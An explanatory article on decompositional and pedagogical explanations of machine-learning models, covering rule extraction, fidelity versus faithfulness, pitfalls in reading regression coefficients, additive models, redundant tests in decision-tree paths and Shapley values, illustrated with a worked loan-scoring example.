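# Decompositional explanations of machine-learning models and the access they require

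## What does it mean to explain a prediction by taking the model apart?

A decompositional explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction using the model's own parts, such as the coefficients of a regression, the branches of a decision tree, or the neurons and weights of a neural network. To produce a pedagogical explanation, someone feeds the model inputs, records the outputs, and infers from them how the model behaves, without looking inside it. Both terms come from research on neural networks in the 1990s. Legal scholars adopted the terms two decades later when debating whether people can demand reasons for automated decisions about them.

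### What there is to open

A trained model is a function that takes in items of information, called input variables, and returns an output such as a score or a class. Its designers choose the function's general form. Training sets the numbers inside that form, called parameters or weights, which then stay the same for every input. In symbols, $y = f(x; \theta)$, where $x$ stands for the input variables, $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the output. Someone who queries the model sees only pairs of $x$ and $y$, and needs access to its internals to see $f$ and $\theta$.

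A lender scores a hypothetical loan applicant who has an income of 30, a debt of 12 (both in thousands) and 2 missed payments. The average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 0.5 missed payments. This applicant therefore earns 10 less than average, owes 2 more and has missed 1.5 more payments.

If the lender uses a linear regression, the whole model is one line:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{income} + b_2 \cdot \text{debt} + b_3 \cdot \text{missed payments}$$

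There are four numbers to find inside it, and anyone who has them can redo the applicant's score on paper.

A decision tree contains tests instead of coefficients. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) shows a made-up tree for diagnosing heart disease. Its root tests the patient's resting electrocardiogram, which has three possible results. Depending on the result, the case goes to a test of whether cholesterol exceeds 200, a test of the patient's sex, or straight to a leaf, an end point labelled "disease" or "okay". Taking the tree apart reveals its tests, their thresholds and the labels, and any one prediction depends only on the tests along a single path. A lender's tree might first test whether an applicant has missed more than one payment, and the applicant above would go down the "yes" branch.

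A neural network has more kinds of part. Its units sit in layers: an input layer that holds the input variables, an output layer that holds the answer, and hidden layers in between. Every connection has a weight, and every unit after the input layer has one further adjustable number, its bias. To get the value of unit $i$, the network multiplies the value $a_j$ of each unit feeding into it by the weight $w_{ij}$ on that connection, adds the products and the bias $b_i$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$:

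$$a_i = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j + b_i\Big)$$

The result $a_i$ is the unit's activation. When Craven was writing, $g$ was usually an S-shaped curve that maps any number into a narrow range. A common choice since then is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $g(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a hidden unit receives the applicant's distances from the average, −10, 2 and 1.5, with weights of −0.1, 0.2 and 1 and a bias of −1. The sum is 1 + 0.4 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.9, and ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the activation is 1.9. For an average applicant, the distances are all zero, the sum is −1, and ReLU makes the activation 0. The activation differs between the two applicants even though the weights are the same. Because activations exist only once there is an input, Craven's list of what defines a trained network includes the pattern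 of connections, the functions applied at the units, and the weights and biases, but not the activations.

Hidden units also make a network harder to interpret than a regression. Each unit combines several input variables, so the effect of a larger debt can depend on income, and no single number inside the network represents the effect of debt.

### From rule extraction to law

In the early 1990s, researchers were trying to turn trained networks into if-then rules that people could read. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified these techniques by five criteria, which *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists. Four concern the language of the rules, their quality, the computation required, and how well a technique carries over to other network designs. The fifth is translucency, or how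 much of the network's internals a technique uses, and the terms in use today come from it.

A decompositional technique extracts rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. A pedagogical technique treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs. An eclectic technique combines the two by using some knowledge of the architecture or weights to aid a procedure that otherwise learns from examples. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) describe decompositional methods as generating rules from the network's parameters, pedagogical methods as generating them from its behaviour, and eclectic methods as having components of both.

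Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed learning rules instead of searching for them, since a network can be queried any number of times. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, credit them with the pedagogical approach and Andrews and colleagues with its name, which came slightly later. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes a later algorithm, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree to imitate a network and never inspects the network's weights. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of training examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates new examples that fit each such branch and has the network classify them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 examples.

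In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) applied this vocabulary to law, asking whether a "right to an explanation" under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, would help people much. They also used the terms more broadly than Andrews and colleagues, who were concerned with extracting rules from neural networks. For Edwards and Veale, a decompositional explanation is any attempt to look inside a model and use its structures, such as weights, neurons or decision trees, to help explain the patterns they encode.

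Edwards and Veale (2017) sort models by how easily they can be taken apart. Regression is decomposable by design, and social scientists routinely use it to explain things. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, take relatively little effort to decompose. A developer can have the training procedure also produce "variable importance scores", as the police in Durham, England, did for a system that predicts reoffending. Deep networks need extra methods, which Edwards and Veale called a hot research area but did not discuss further.

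They add that all decompositional explanation "requires access to the bulk of the model structure itself". A pedagogical explanation needs only answers to queries, so they expected it to raise fewer objections about trade secrets. The survey *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that decompositional rule extraction requires full access to the network's information. "Bulk" is probably more accurate for the general case, since methods differ in how much of the model's internals they use.

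### Three distinctions that run together

Whether an explanation is decompositional depends on where it comes from, which is separate from what it covers. The Durham example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Variable importance scores rank the input variables over the forest as a whole. Edwards and Veale count them as decompositional, yet a person with a high risk score would learn very little from them about why that score was high. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Edwards and Veale make roughly this distinction in their own terms, "subject-centric" and "model-centric", and they are explicit that either kind can be decompositional or pedagogical.

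Both decompositional and pedagogical explanations can be local or global. Multiplying the lender's regression coefficients by the applicant's figures gives a local decompositional explanation, while the coefficients by themselves are a global one. A TREPAN tree is a global pedagogical explanation. Resubmitting the application with a smaller and smaller debt until the answer changes gives a local pedagogical explanation.

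Some of the confusion is only about terms. Craven called a method "local" if it extracts rules unit by unit, and "global" if it describes the outputs directly in terms of the inputs. The literature review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) therefore classifies his global methods as pedagogical and his local ones as decompositional or eclectic. Today a "local" explanation is one that covers a single case, so anyone who reads the older work with that meaning in mind will mistake rules that describe an entire network for an explanation of one case.

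Explanations also differ in when they are made. Some models are readable as they stand, so the explanation is built in. For others, someone has to construct it afterwards. A decompositional explanation can be either kind. In regression it is built in, whereas Odense and d'Avila Garcez construct it afterwards by extracting rules from the layers of ordinary image-recognition networks that nobody designed to be readable. A pedagogical explanation always comes afterwards, because it needs a finished model to query.

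Edwards and Veale use the term "decoupled" slightly inconsistently. They introduce both styles of explanation as decoupled, meaning that explaining is a separate job from predicting. But their first example of the decompositional style is regression, where the two jobs aren't separate because the equation that produces the score also explains it.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

If an explanation can itself produce predictions, we can test it by giving it and the model the same inputs and counting how often they agree. This rate of agreement is called fidelity. Craven and Shavlik measured it for TREPAN on four tasks, and it ranged from 85.7 percent for recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) to 95.9 percent for congressional voting records. Fidelity is different from accuracy. On heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5 percent of the time and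 the extracted tree 81.8 percent, while the two agreed on 94.1 percent of cases.

That leaves about 6 percent of heart patients for whom the tree describes a different decision from the one the network made. Edwards and Veale ask whether such mismatches occur at random. Simplifying a model tends to discard its unusual cases, and people with unusual records may be the most likely to feel misjudged and ask for an explanation. Edwards and Veale knew of no empirical research on this question.

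Faithfulness is a stricter requirement. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper's example of what may be the worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. Usage varies across the literature. Ras and colleagues, for instance, use "faithful" to mean fidelity, that is, matching the model's input-output mapping.

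Perfect fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, and small networks that do arithmetic show why. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after division by 59. Clocks do the same with 12: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Earlier researchers had opened networks of this type and found what looked like a clock inside. Each number became a point on a circle, and the network multiplied coordinates together in a way that adds the two angles. It then gave every candidate answer $c$ the score

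$$\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

where $w$ is a fixed angle per step around the circle. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Zhong and colleagues found that a slightly different network, one without the attention mechanism that makes such multiplication easy, does something else. It too puts the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$, so the network can find the sum by working out which slice the midpoint falls in (hence "pizza"). The scores become

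$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cdot \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the same for every candidate $c$, so it cannot change which one scores highest, and with an odd number like 59 it is never exactly zero. Both procedures therefore give the same, correct answer to all 3,481 possible sums. Someone who is told that a correctly adding pizza network works like a clock cannot disprove that explanation by testing the network on sums.

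Measurements beyond the final answers show that the clock procedure is the wrong explanation for the pizza network. The clock procedure treats its two inputs differently when it multiplies them, so small changes to one generally affect a score differently from small changes to the other. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were and got 99.37 percent in the pizza network, compared with 33.36 percent in the clock network. They also isolated one circle at a time in the pizza network and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula.

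The distinction also matters for predicting errors. When $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. The intact network compensates by using several circles. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall, and to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. Someone who accepted the clock explanation would have had no reason to expect failures at those differences.

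How wrong the clock explanation is depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the pizza networks and argues that clocks and pizzas are low-level variants of a single scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In this scheme, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of spaced-out candidates, and the overlap between the sets picks out one. If so, the clock explanation is wrong about the multiplication but roughly right about the overall plan. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in the pizza account. Zhong and colleagues had opened the network but treated one layer as a black box, checking that it doubles an angle only by running every possible input through it and looking at the outputs.

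Few models are small enough to check this way. For language models, researchers instead use indirect tests of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but it also cites a minimum requirement that a method's explanations should change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. If an explanation stays the same, it isn't about the model. A method that uses the weights can still fail this test, because its output may depend almost entirely on the input.

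## How much does a regression equation explain?

A regression's equation is also its explanation, but it is less clear how much a reader learns from it. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, questions whether a reader can easily see from the formula which terms have the largest effect, or why one case gets an unusually high or low prediction.

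### Reading off a prediction

A linear regression can give any number as its score, but a lender who wants the probability of repayment needs a number between 0 and 1. A logistic regression therefore uses the same kind of weighted sum to give the log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO has used logistic regression for its credit models and gave interpretability as a reason.

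Suppose the lender's equation is

$$\text{log-odds} = 1.0 + 0.05 \cdot \text{income} - 0.10 \cdot \text{debt} - 0.80 \cdot \text{missed payments}$$

For the applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 missed payments, this gives 1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.3. The lender converts log-odds $z$ into a probability with the formula $e^z/(1+e^z)$, which here gives about 0.43. With the average figures of 40, 10 and 0.5, the log-odds are 1.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the probability is about 0.83.

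The terms 1.5, −1.2 and −1.6 are not yet much of an explanation. The income term is positive for everyone who has an income, including people whose low income hurts their score. Molnar, in *Explain Individual Predictions*, works through a model of bicycle rentals and points out that the effects in one case make sense only in comparison with the same effects across the data. The simplest comparison is with the average. Subtracting the average applicant's equation from this applicant's cancels the constant and leaves one contribution for each input variable:

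$$\text{contribution}_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the coefficient, $x_i$ is the applicant's figure and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average. Income contributes 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, debt contributes −0.10 × 2 = −0.2, and missed payments contribute −0.80 × 1.5 = −1.2. The contributions sum to −1.9, which is exactly the difference −0.3 − 1.6.

The variables' contributions add up in log-odds but not in probabilities, because the conversion from log-odds follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a probability of 0.5. Changing only an average applicant's missed payments lowers the probability from 83.2 to 59.9 percent, a fall of 23.3 points. If income and debt have already lowered it to 71.1 percent, the same missed payments lower it to 42.6 percent, a fall of 28.5 points. Changing the three variables one at a time from the average gives falls of 8.2, 3.0 and 23.3 points, which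 add up to 34.5, but changing all three together gives a fall of 40.6. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging each variable's effect over all the orders in which the variables could change. Another option is to use odds, since each missed payment multiplies any applicant's odds by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45.

### Compared with whom?

The equation does not determine whether the average applicant is the right comparison. US lenders must tell people the principal reasons for turning them down. When a scoring system made the decision, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods for choosing those reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing mark. In a linear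 equation, the applicant's shortfall on a factor is the contribution $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, so the two methods differ only in which group's average is used for $\bar{x}_i$.

Suppose that applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of 30, a debt of 6 and 1.5 missed payments.

| Input variable | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Contribution | Average of those just passing | Contribution |
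|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | −0.2 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −1.9 | | −1.0 |

Under the first method, the main reason is missed payments and debt comes last, while under the second, the main reason is debt and income isn't a reason. Both lists are correct, even though the equation and the applicant are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide up a prediction, concludes that the results are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as this one, and that researchers should state them.

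Some models have a built-in reference point. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) analyses PREDICT, a regression that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It has separate equations for men and women, and each measures age from the average, which is 51.8 for men and 56.1 for women. Being 54 therefore raises the estimated risk for a man and lowers it for a woman, relative to the reference point for their sex.

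### Where the coefficients mislead

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its variable. The lender's coefficient for income is 0.05, but it would be 0.00005 if the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of thousands. Contributions don't depend on the units, since −10 × 0.05 and −10,000 × 0.00005 are both −0.5.

Correlated input variables are harder to deal with. Suppose that every past borrower's debt was exactly a quarter of their income. Then the following equation fits the lender's records just as well as the original:

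$$\text{log-odds} = 1.0 + 0.01 \cdot \text{income} + 0.06 \cdot \text{debt} - 0.80 \cdot \text{missed payments}$$

For all those borrowers, the income and debt terms add up to 0.025 · income in both equations, so the predictions are the same. But in the new equation, debt counts in an applicant's favour. The two equations give different predictions only for people whose debt is not a quarter of their income. This applicant's debt is 12, while a quarter of their income is 7.5, so the original equation gives a probability of 0.43 and the new one gives 0.60.

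Correlations in real data are seldom exact, so training settles on one set of coefficients, but a slightly different sample could lead to quite different ones. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study that fitted models to responses to just 96 images, notes that correlation among the predictors makes the weights less stable but doesn't reduce performance. The coefficients also depend on the choice of variables. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

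A variable can get a large coefficient when it carries no information about the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two sensors recording brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$. The second picks up only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is $x_1 - x_2$, so the weights are 1 and −1, and someone who compares their sizes will conclude that both sensors detect the signal. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. In another of the paper's examples, the sensor with no information gets twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

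The same thing could happen to a lender. Suppose its records show last month's income, including any one-off bonus, and also show the bonus separately. If the bonus has no bearing on repayment, it will still get a negative coefficient, because subtracting it from the total recovers the person's regular income.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) separates two aims, understanding a model and using the model to understand the world. He accepts that coefficients depend heavily on the choice of variables, but considers this a problem for the second aim. That seems right for an applicant who asks what produced their score, because with the same total income, a bigger bonus really would lower it. The distinction is little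 help to a lender who reads the coefficients to find out what makes people repay.

A coefficient describes how a model's prediction changes with an input, but changing that input in real life may not have the same effect on the outcome. Lipton mentions a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have put patients with asthma in danger. Similarly, borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which improves their debt ratio without making them any more able to repay.

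Two further difficulties concern the model itself, so Räz's distinction doesn't remove them. One is interaction. If the lender adds the term −0.05 · debt · missed payments, an extra thousand of debt lowers the log-odds by 0.10 for someone with no missed payments and by 0.20 for someone with two, so no single number describes the effect of debt. If the lender then measures missed payments as the difference from their average of 0.5, the coefficient of debt changes from −0.10 to −0.125, although every prediction stays the same.

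The other difficulty is derived inputs. Analysts often compress many correlated measurements into a few weighted sums, called principal components, before fitting a regression. *A multimodal imaging–based integrative framework for HIV-associated cognitive impairment and treatment response* did this with brain scans, so its coefficients describe the components rather than the original measurements. The study used an algorithm to translate the weights back to those measurements. Without such a step, a reader has exact coefficients for quantities with no clear meaning.

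### Understanding the parts and grasping the whole

Lipton distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Decomposability is narrower than decompositional explanation, which people also attempt on models whose parts have no obvious meaning. The lender's equation is both simulatable and decomposable. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts readable models by this distinction.

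As a regression model grows, its equation can become too long for a person to work through in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what counts as reasonable, but human patience varies only within limits, and Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough variables could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz replies that extra inputs make every kind of model harder to grasp, so size is not a weakness specific to linear models.

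Merry and colleagues turn the point into a test, which requires a checkable account of what each part of a model does and how the parts combine, in terms the intended audience can understand. A regression with 10,000 coefficients easily meets the first requirement, since each variable adds a fixed amount per unit. The second is harder to meet, because the audience learns almost nothing from the true statement that all 10,000 variables combine additively. If the variables fall into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory results, someone may be able to explain the groups and then how they combine. If the variables are arbitrary, there may be no such groups, which would leave the model as a whole unexplained even though each part is explained.

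Merry and colleagues treat neural networks similarly. In a dense network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the structure doesn't show where one meaningful component ends and another begins. They calculate that even a network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has about $10^{101}$ possible sets of connections. In a sparse network, most connections are missing, and the remaining ones mark out candidate components. A sparse network could therefore be explainable when a large regression is not.

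The argument about boundaries is more convincing than the count. By the same count, the 10,000-variable regression has $2^{10000}$ sets of connections, far more than the small network, yet its parts are easy to explain. The claim about sparse networks remains largely undemonstrated, because the only model that Merry and colleagues explain in full is PREDICT, which has 12 input variables and 3 interaction terms. They present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in another way.

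### Curves instead of coefficients

Linear models are easy to read partly because each variable makes its own separate contribution, and partly because a given change in a variable always has the same effect. A generalised additive model keeps the first property and gives up the second. It replaces each coefficient with a curve learned from the data:

$$\text{log-odds} = b_0 + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{missed payments})$$

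The curve for debt might be flat up to 15 and then fall steeply, a shape that no single coefficient can express. To find the contribution of debt, a reader looks up the height of the curve at 12 and subtracts its average height over all applicants. Many recent versions also include a surface $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as a heat map. Pairs are about the limit for a readable equation, because nobody can draw a joint effect of four or five variables on a page.

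Linear models can perform much worse than more complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a measure of classification performance on which 1 is perfect. On three datasets, logistic regression scores within 0.04 of XGBoost, a program that adds up many decision trees. On three others it falls more than 0.4 behind, and in the worst case it scores 0.358 while XGBoost scores 0.974.

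Curves seem to recover much of this loss. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model, on 430 datasets in total, and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more input variables, but that advantage shrank over time. Most of these networks were small, however. Among those whose size the papers reported, about two thirds had fewer than roughly 150 parameters. Results also clustered strongly by paper, so how a team built and tuned its models may have mattered as much as the type of model.

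In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with pairwise surfaces against stronger competition. On a benchmark of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. They then removed whole regions of the data from training and tested on those regions. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, another program that combines decision trees, on 18 of 22 datasets. However, two datasets account for about 60 percent of its average advantage, so that average is less solid than the 18 wins might imply.

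The surfaces that make the model more accurate also make it harder to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that a version with only single-variable curves did worse. Their full model has a surface for every pair of variables, so 12 input variables would give 66 surfaces. Some of their curves also bend sharply where no data support the shape. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in popular additive models are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. He restricts every surface to a simple bump. On six benchmarks, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs.

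### What the lender has to disclose

The applicant can check the score only if the lender discloses the constant, the coefficients and all the preprocessing, including the units and any grouping of values into bands. Without the preprocessing, the coefficients can be useless. If the lender's software first converts income to (income − 40)/20, the coefficient becomes 1.0, and an applicant with an income of 30 who multiplies it by the coefficient gets 30 instead of −0.5. For an additive model, the lender must also disclose the curves and surfaces, as formulas or tables.

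To explain the score by contributions, the lender must also give the reference averages and say which group of applicants they describe. The coefficients may be hard to keep secret, since an outsider with enough exact scores can work them out. Detecting a suppressor takes information that the equation doesn't contain. Haufe and colleagues calculate the covariance between each input variable and the model's output. In the sensor example, this is zero for the sensor that records only the heartbeat. For that calculation, the lender would have to supply the applicants' data or at least the covariances between the input variables.

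## What do the branches of one tree, or of a thousand, explain?

Suppose the lender replaces its equation with a decision tree, tree A, trained on 100 past borrowers. The tree first checks whether someone has missed any payments. Anyone who hasn't gets a repayment probability of 0.9, and 60 of the 100 borrowers are in this group. For everyone else, it checks income and gives 0.6 at 35 or more (20 borrowers) and 0.2 below 35 (20 borrowers). The applicant, with 2 missed payments and an income of 30, gets 0.2.

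The natural explanation of a tree's prediction is the path from the root to the leaf, such as "this person has missed payments and earns less than 35." It is exact, fits in a sentence, and, unlike the contributions in a regression, doesn't depend on a comparison group. It can still mislead, because a path may contain tests that aren't needed for the prediction.

### Tests that a path does not need

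Suppose the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.5. A second applicant has missed a payment but earns 45, so the tree gives 0.6 and the lender approves. The path is "has missed payments, earns 35 or more", but the first condition doesn't affect the decision, because everyone who earns 35 or more gets approved whether or not they have missed a payment.

This is the simplest case in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), which compares each path with a minimal sufficient set. Such a set guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other input variables, but no longer does so if any member is removed. The second applicant's minimal set contains only "earns 35 or more". For the first applicant, whom the lender turns down, the set must include both tests.

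A program finds a minimal set by going through the variables on the path one at a time. It lets each variable take any value and checks whether the input could then reach a leaf with a different decision. If not, it drops the variable. The check uses leaves throughout the tree, so an applicant who receives only their own path cannot run it.

Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. Interpretable AI is marketed for its readable trees, and they limited it to six levels. ITI grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9 percent of those in ITI's contained an unneeded test. Those paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 percent of all possible inputs, respectively. The share of real people affected could be higher or lower, because people aren't spread evenly over the possible inputs.

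*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that better tree-building can't remove the problem. If a rule outputs yes when any one of $m$ conditions holds, a tree that tests the conditions in any order has a path on which the first $m-1$ are false and the last is true. That path has $m$ tests, but the last one alone is sufficient for the answer. Four trees from programs that search for the best sparse tree had unneeded tests on 55 to 75 percent of their paths. The 24 example trees the paper lists from textbooks and articles all had at least one path with an unneeded test.

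Deep trees give the largest reductions. On a thyroid dataset, one path of length 40 shrank to five or six variables. Part of this reduction probably comes from repetition, because ITI often tests the same variable many times. In the 2020 experiments, it built a tree 88 levels deep for a dataset with two input variables.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees ought not to count as interpretable, as long as interpretable means succinct. That condition matters because a path with an unneeded test is still a faithful record of the steps the tree took, though it is wrong about which facts the decision depended on. Removing the unneeded tests is quick, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 for ITI. A harder problem is that a path can have more than one minimal set of tests. One path of length 10 had 39, so somebody has to choose which one to give the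 applicant as the reason.

### A thousand paths at once

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. A boosted model adds the outputs, and training fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. In both, an applicant follows one path through every tree. One benchmark model in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has 8 input variables and 1,000 trees, with about 3,700 leaves per tree and up to 16 levels. A single prediction can involve 16,000 tests of those 8 variables.

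A list of the paths through a thousand trees is too long to read, and each path also explains less than it would in a single tree. A single tree's path determines the whole prediction, but in an ensemble it determines only that tree's share of the total, and the next tree may move the total in the opposite direction for the same income. In boosted trees, a leaf's value is a correction to a running total, so it has little meaning by itself. The quick check for unneeded tests also stops working, because a change that makes no difference in one tree can make one in another, and checking all the combinations is computationally hard.

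People therefore replace the paths with numbers. The oldest kind is a global importance score, like those for the Durham police's forest. A common version measures how much each variable's splits separate the training records by outcome. If a share $p$ of a group repaid, the group's Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero when everyone in the group had the same outcome.

In tree A, 70 percent of borrowers repaid, so the impurity at the root is 0.42. The test for missed payments produces a group of 60 with impurity 0.18 and a group of 40 with impurity 0.48. Their weighted average is 0.30, which is 0.12 below the root, so missed payments have an importance of 0.12. The income test lowers the impurity of the group of 40 from 0.48 to 0.40. Only 40 percent of the records reach this test, so income has an importance of 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. Missed payments therefore account for 79 percent of the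 total importance. For a forest, the program does the same for every split in every tree and combines the results.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, found forest importance scores unreliable when the input variables differ in scale or in their number of categories. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe the impurity version of these scores as biased towards variables with many possible split points. Training tries every available threshold and keeps the one that looks best. An income variable with 50 distinct values offers 49 thresholds and a yes/no variable offers one, so income is more likely to offer a split that looks good by chance, which inflates its importance score. Nembrini and colleagues offer a correction that removes the effect of the number of categories and is almost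 as fast to compute as the standard score.

An alternative is to shuffle one variable's values among the records and measure how much the model's error grows. Computing this permutation score requires only queries to the model and data with known outcomes, so the method is pedagogical.

### Dividing up one prediction

For a single case, the simplest method records how the expected output changes after each test along the path. Before any test, the expected output of tree A is the average over the training records, 0.7. After the test on missed payments, it is 0.4, the average of the two lower leaves. After the test on income, it is 0.2. The method therefore attributes −0.30 to missed payments and −0.20 to income. In an ensemble, these contributions add up across the trees in the same way as the trees' outputs.

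*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows a flaw in this method using two trees. The first predicts a risk of 80 for someone with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. It tests fever first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the method gives fever 20 and cough 40 for someone with both. The second tree adds 10 whenever there is a cough, and tests cough first. Cough now gets 25 and fever gets 40. The second tree relies more on cough than the first does, but cough gets less credit because the method favours whichever feature is tested last. Importance scores based on impurity or on the number of splits also fail on this example.

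The cure is to consider every order in which the variables could become known. This requires a value $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the variables in a set $S$ are known. In tree A, if the applicant's income is known but not the missed payments, a program can't choose a branch at the root. It follows both, weighted by the number of training records in each: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The four values are:

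| Known about the applicant | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| Missed payments | 0.40 |
| Income | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If missed payments come first, they change the output by −0.30 and income then changes it by −0.20, as in the path account. If income comes first, it changes the output by −0.08 and missed payments then change it by −0.42. The averages, −0.36 for missed payments and −0.14 for income, are the Shapley values. They add up to −0.5, the full change in the output from 0.7 to 0.2.

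With $n$ input variables, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the effect of revealing variable $i$ once the variables in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among its players.

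Lundberg and colleagues defend Shapley values with a uniqueness result. Once $v$ is fixed, no other way of dividing a prediction into one amount per variable adds up correctly, gives nothing to missing variables, and never lowers a variable's credit when the model relies on it more. In the fever example, cough's credit rises from 30 to 35 when the model relies on it more. They also showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the credit for the 60-point rise in risk above the average. The most popular answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is weak support because the test used one tiny tree in which the two symptoms play the same role.

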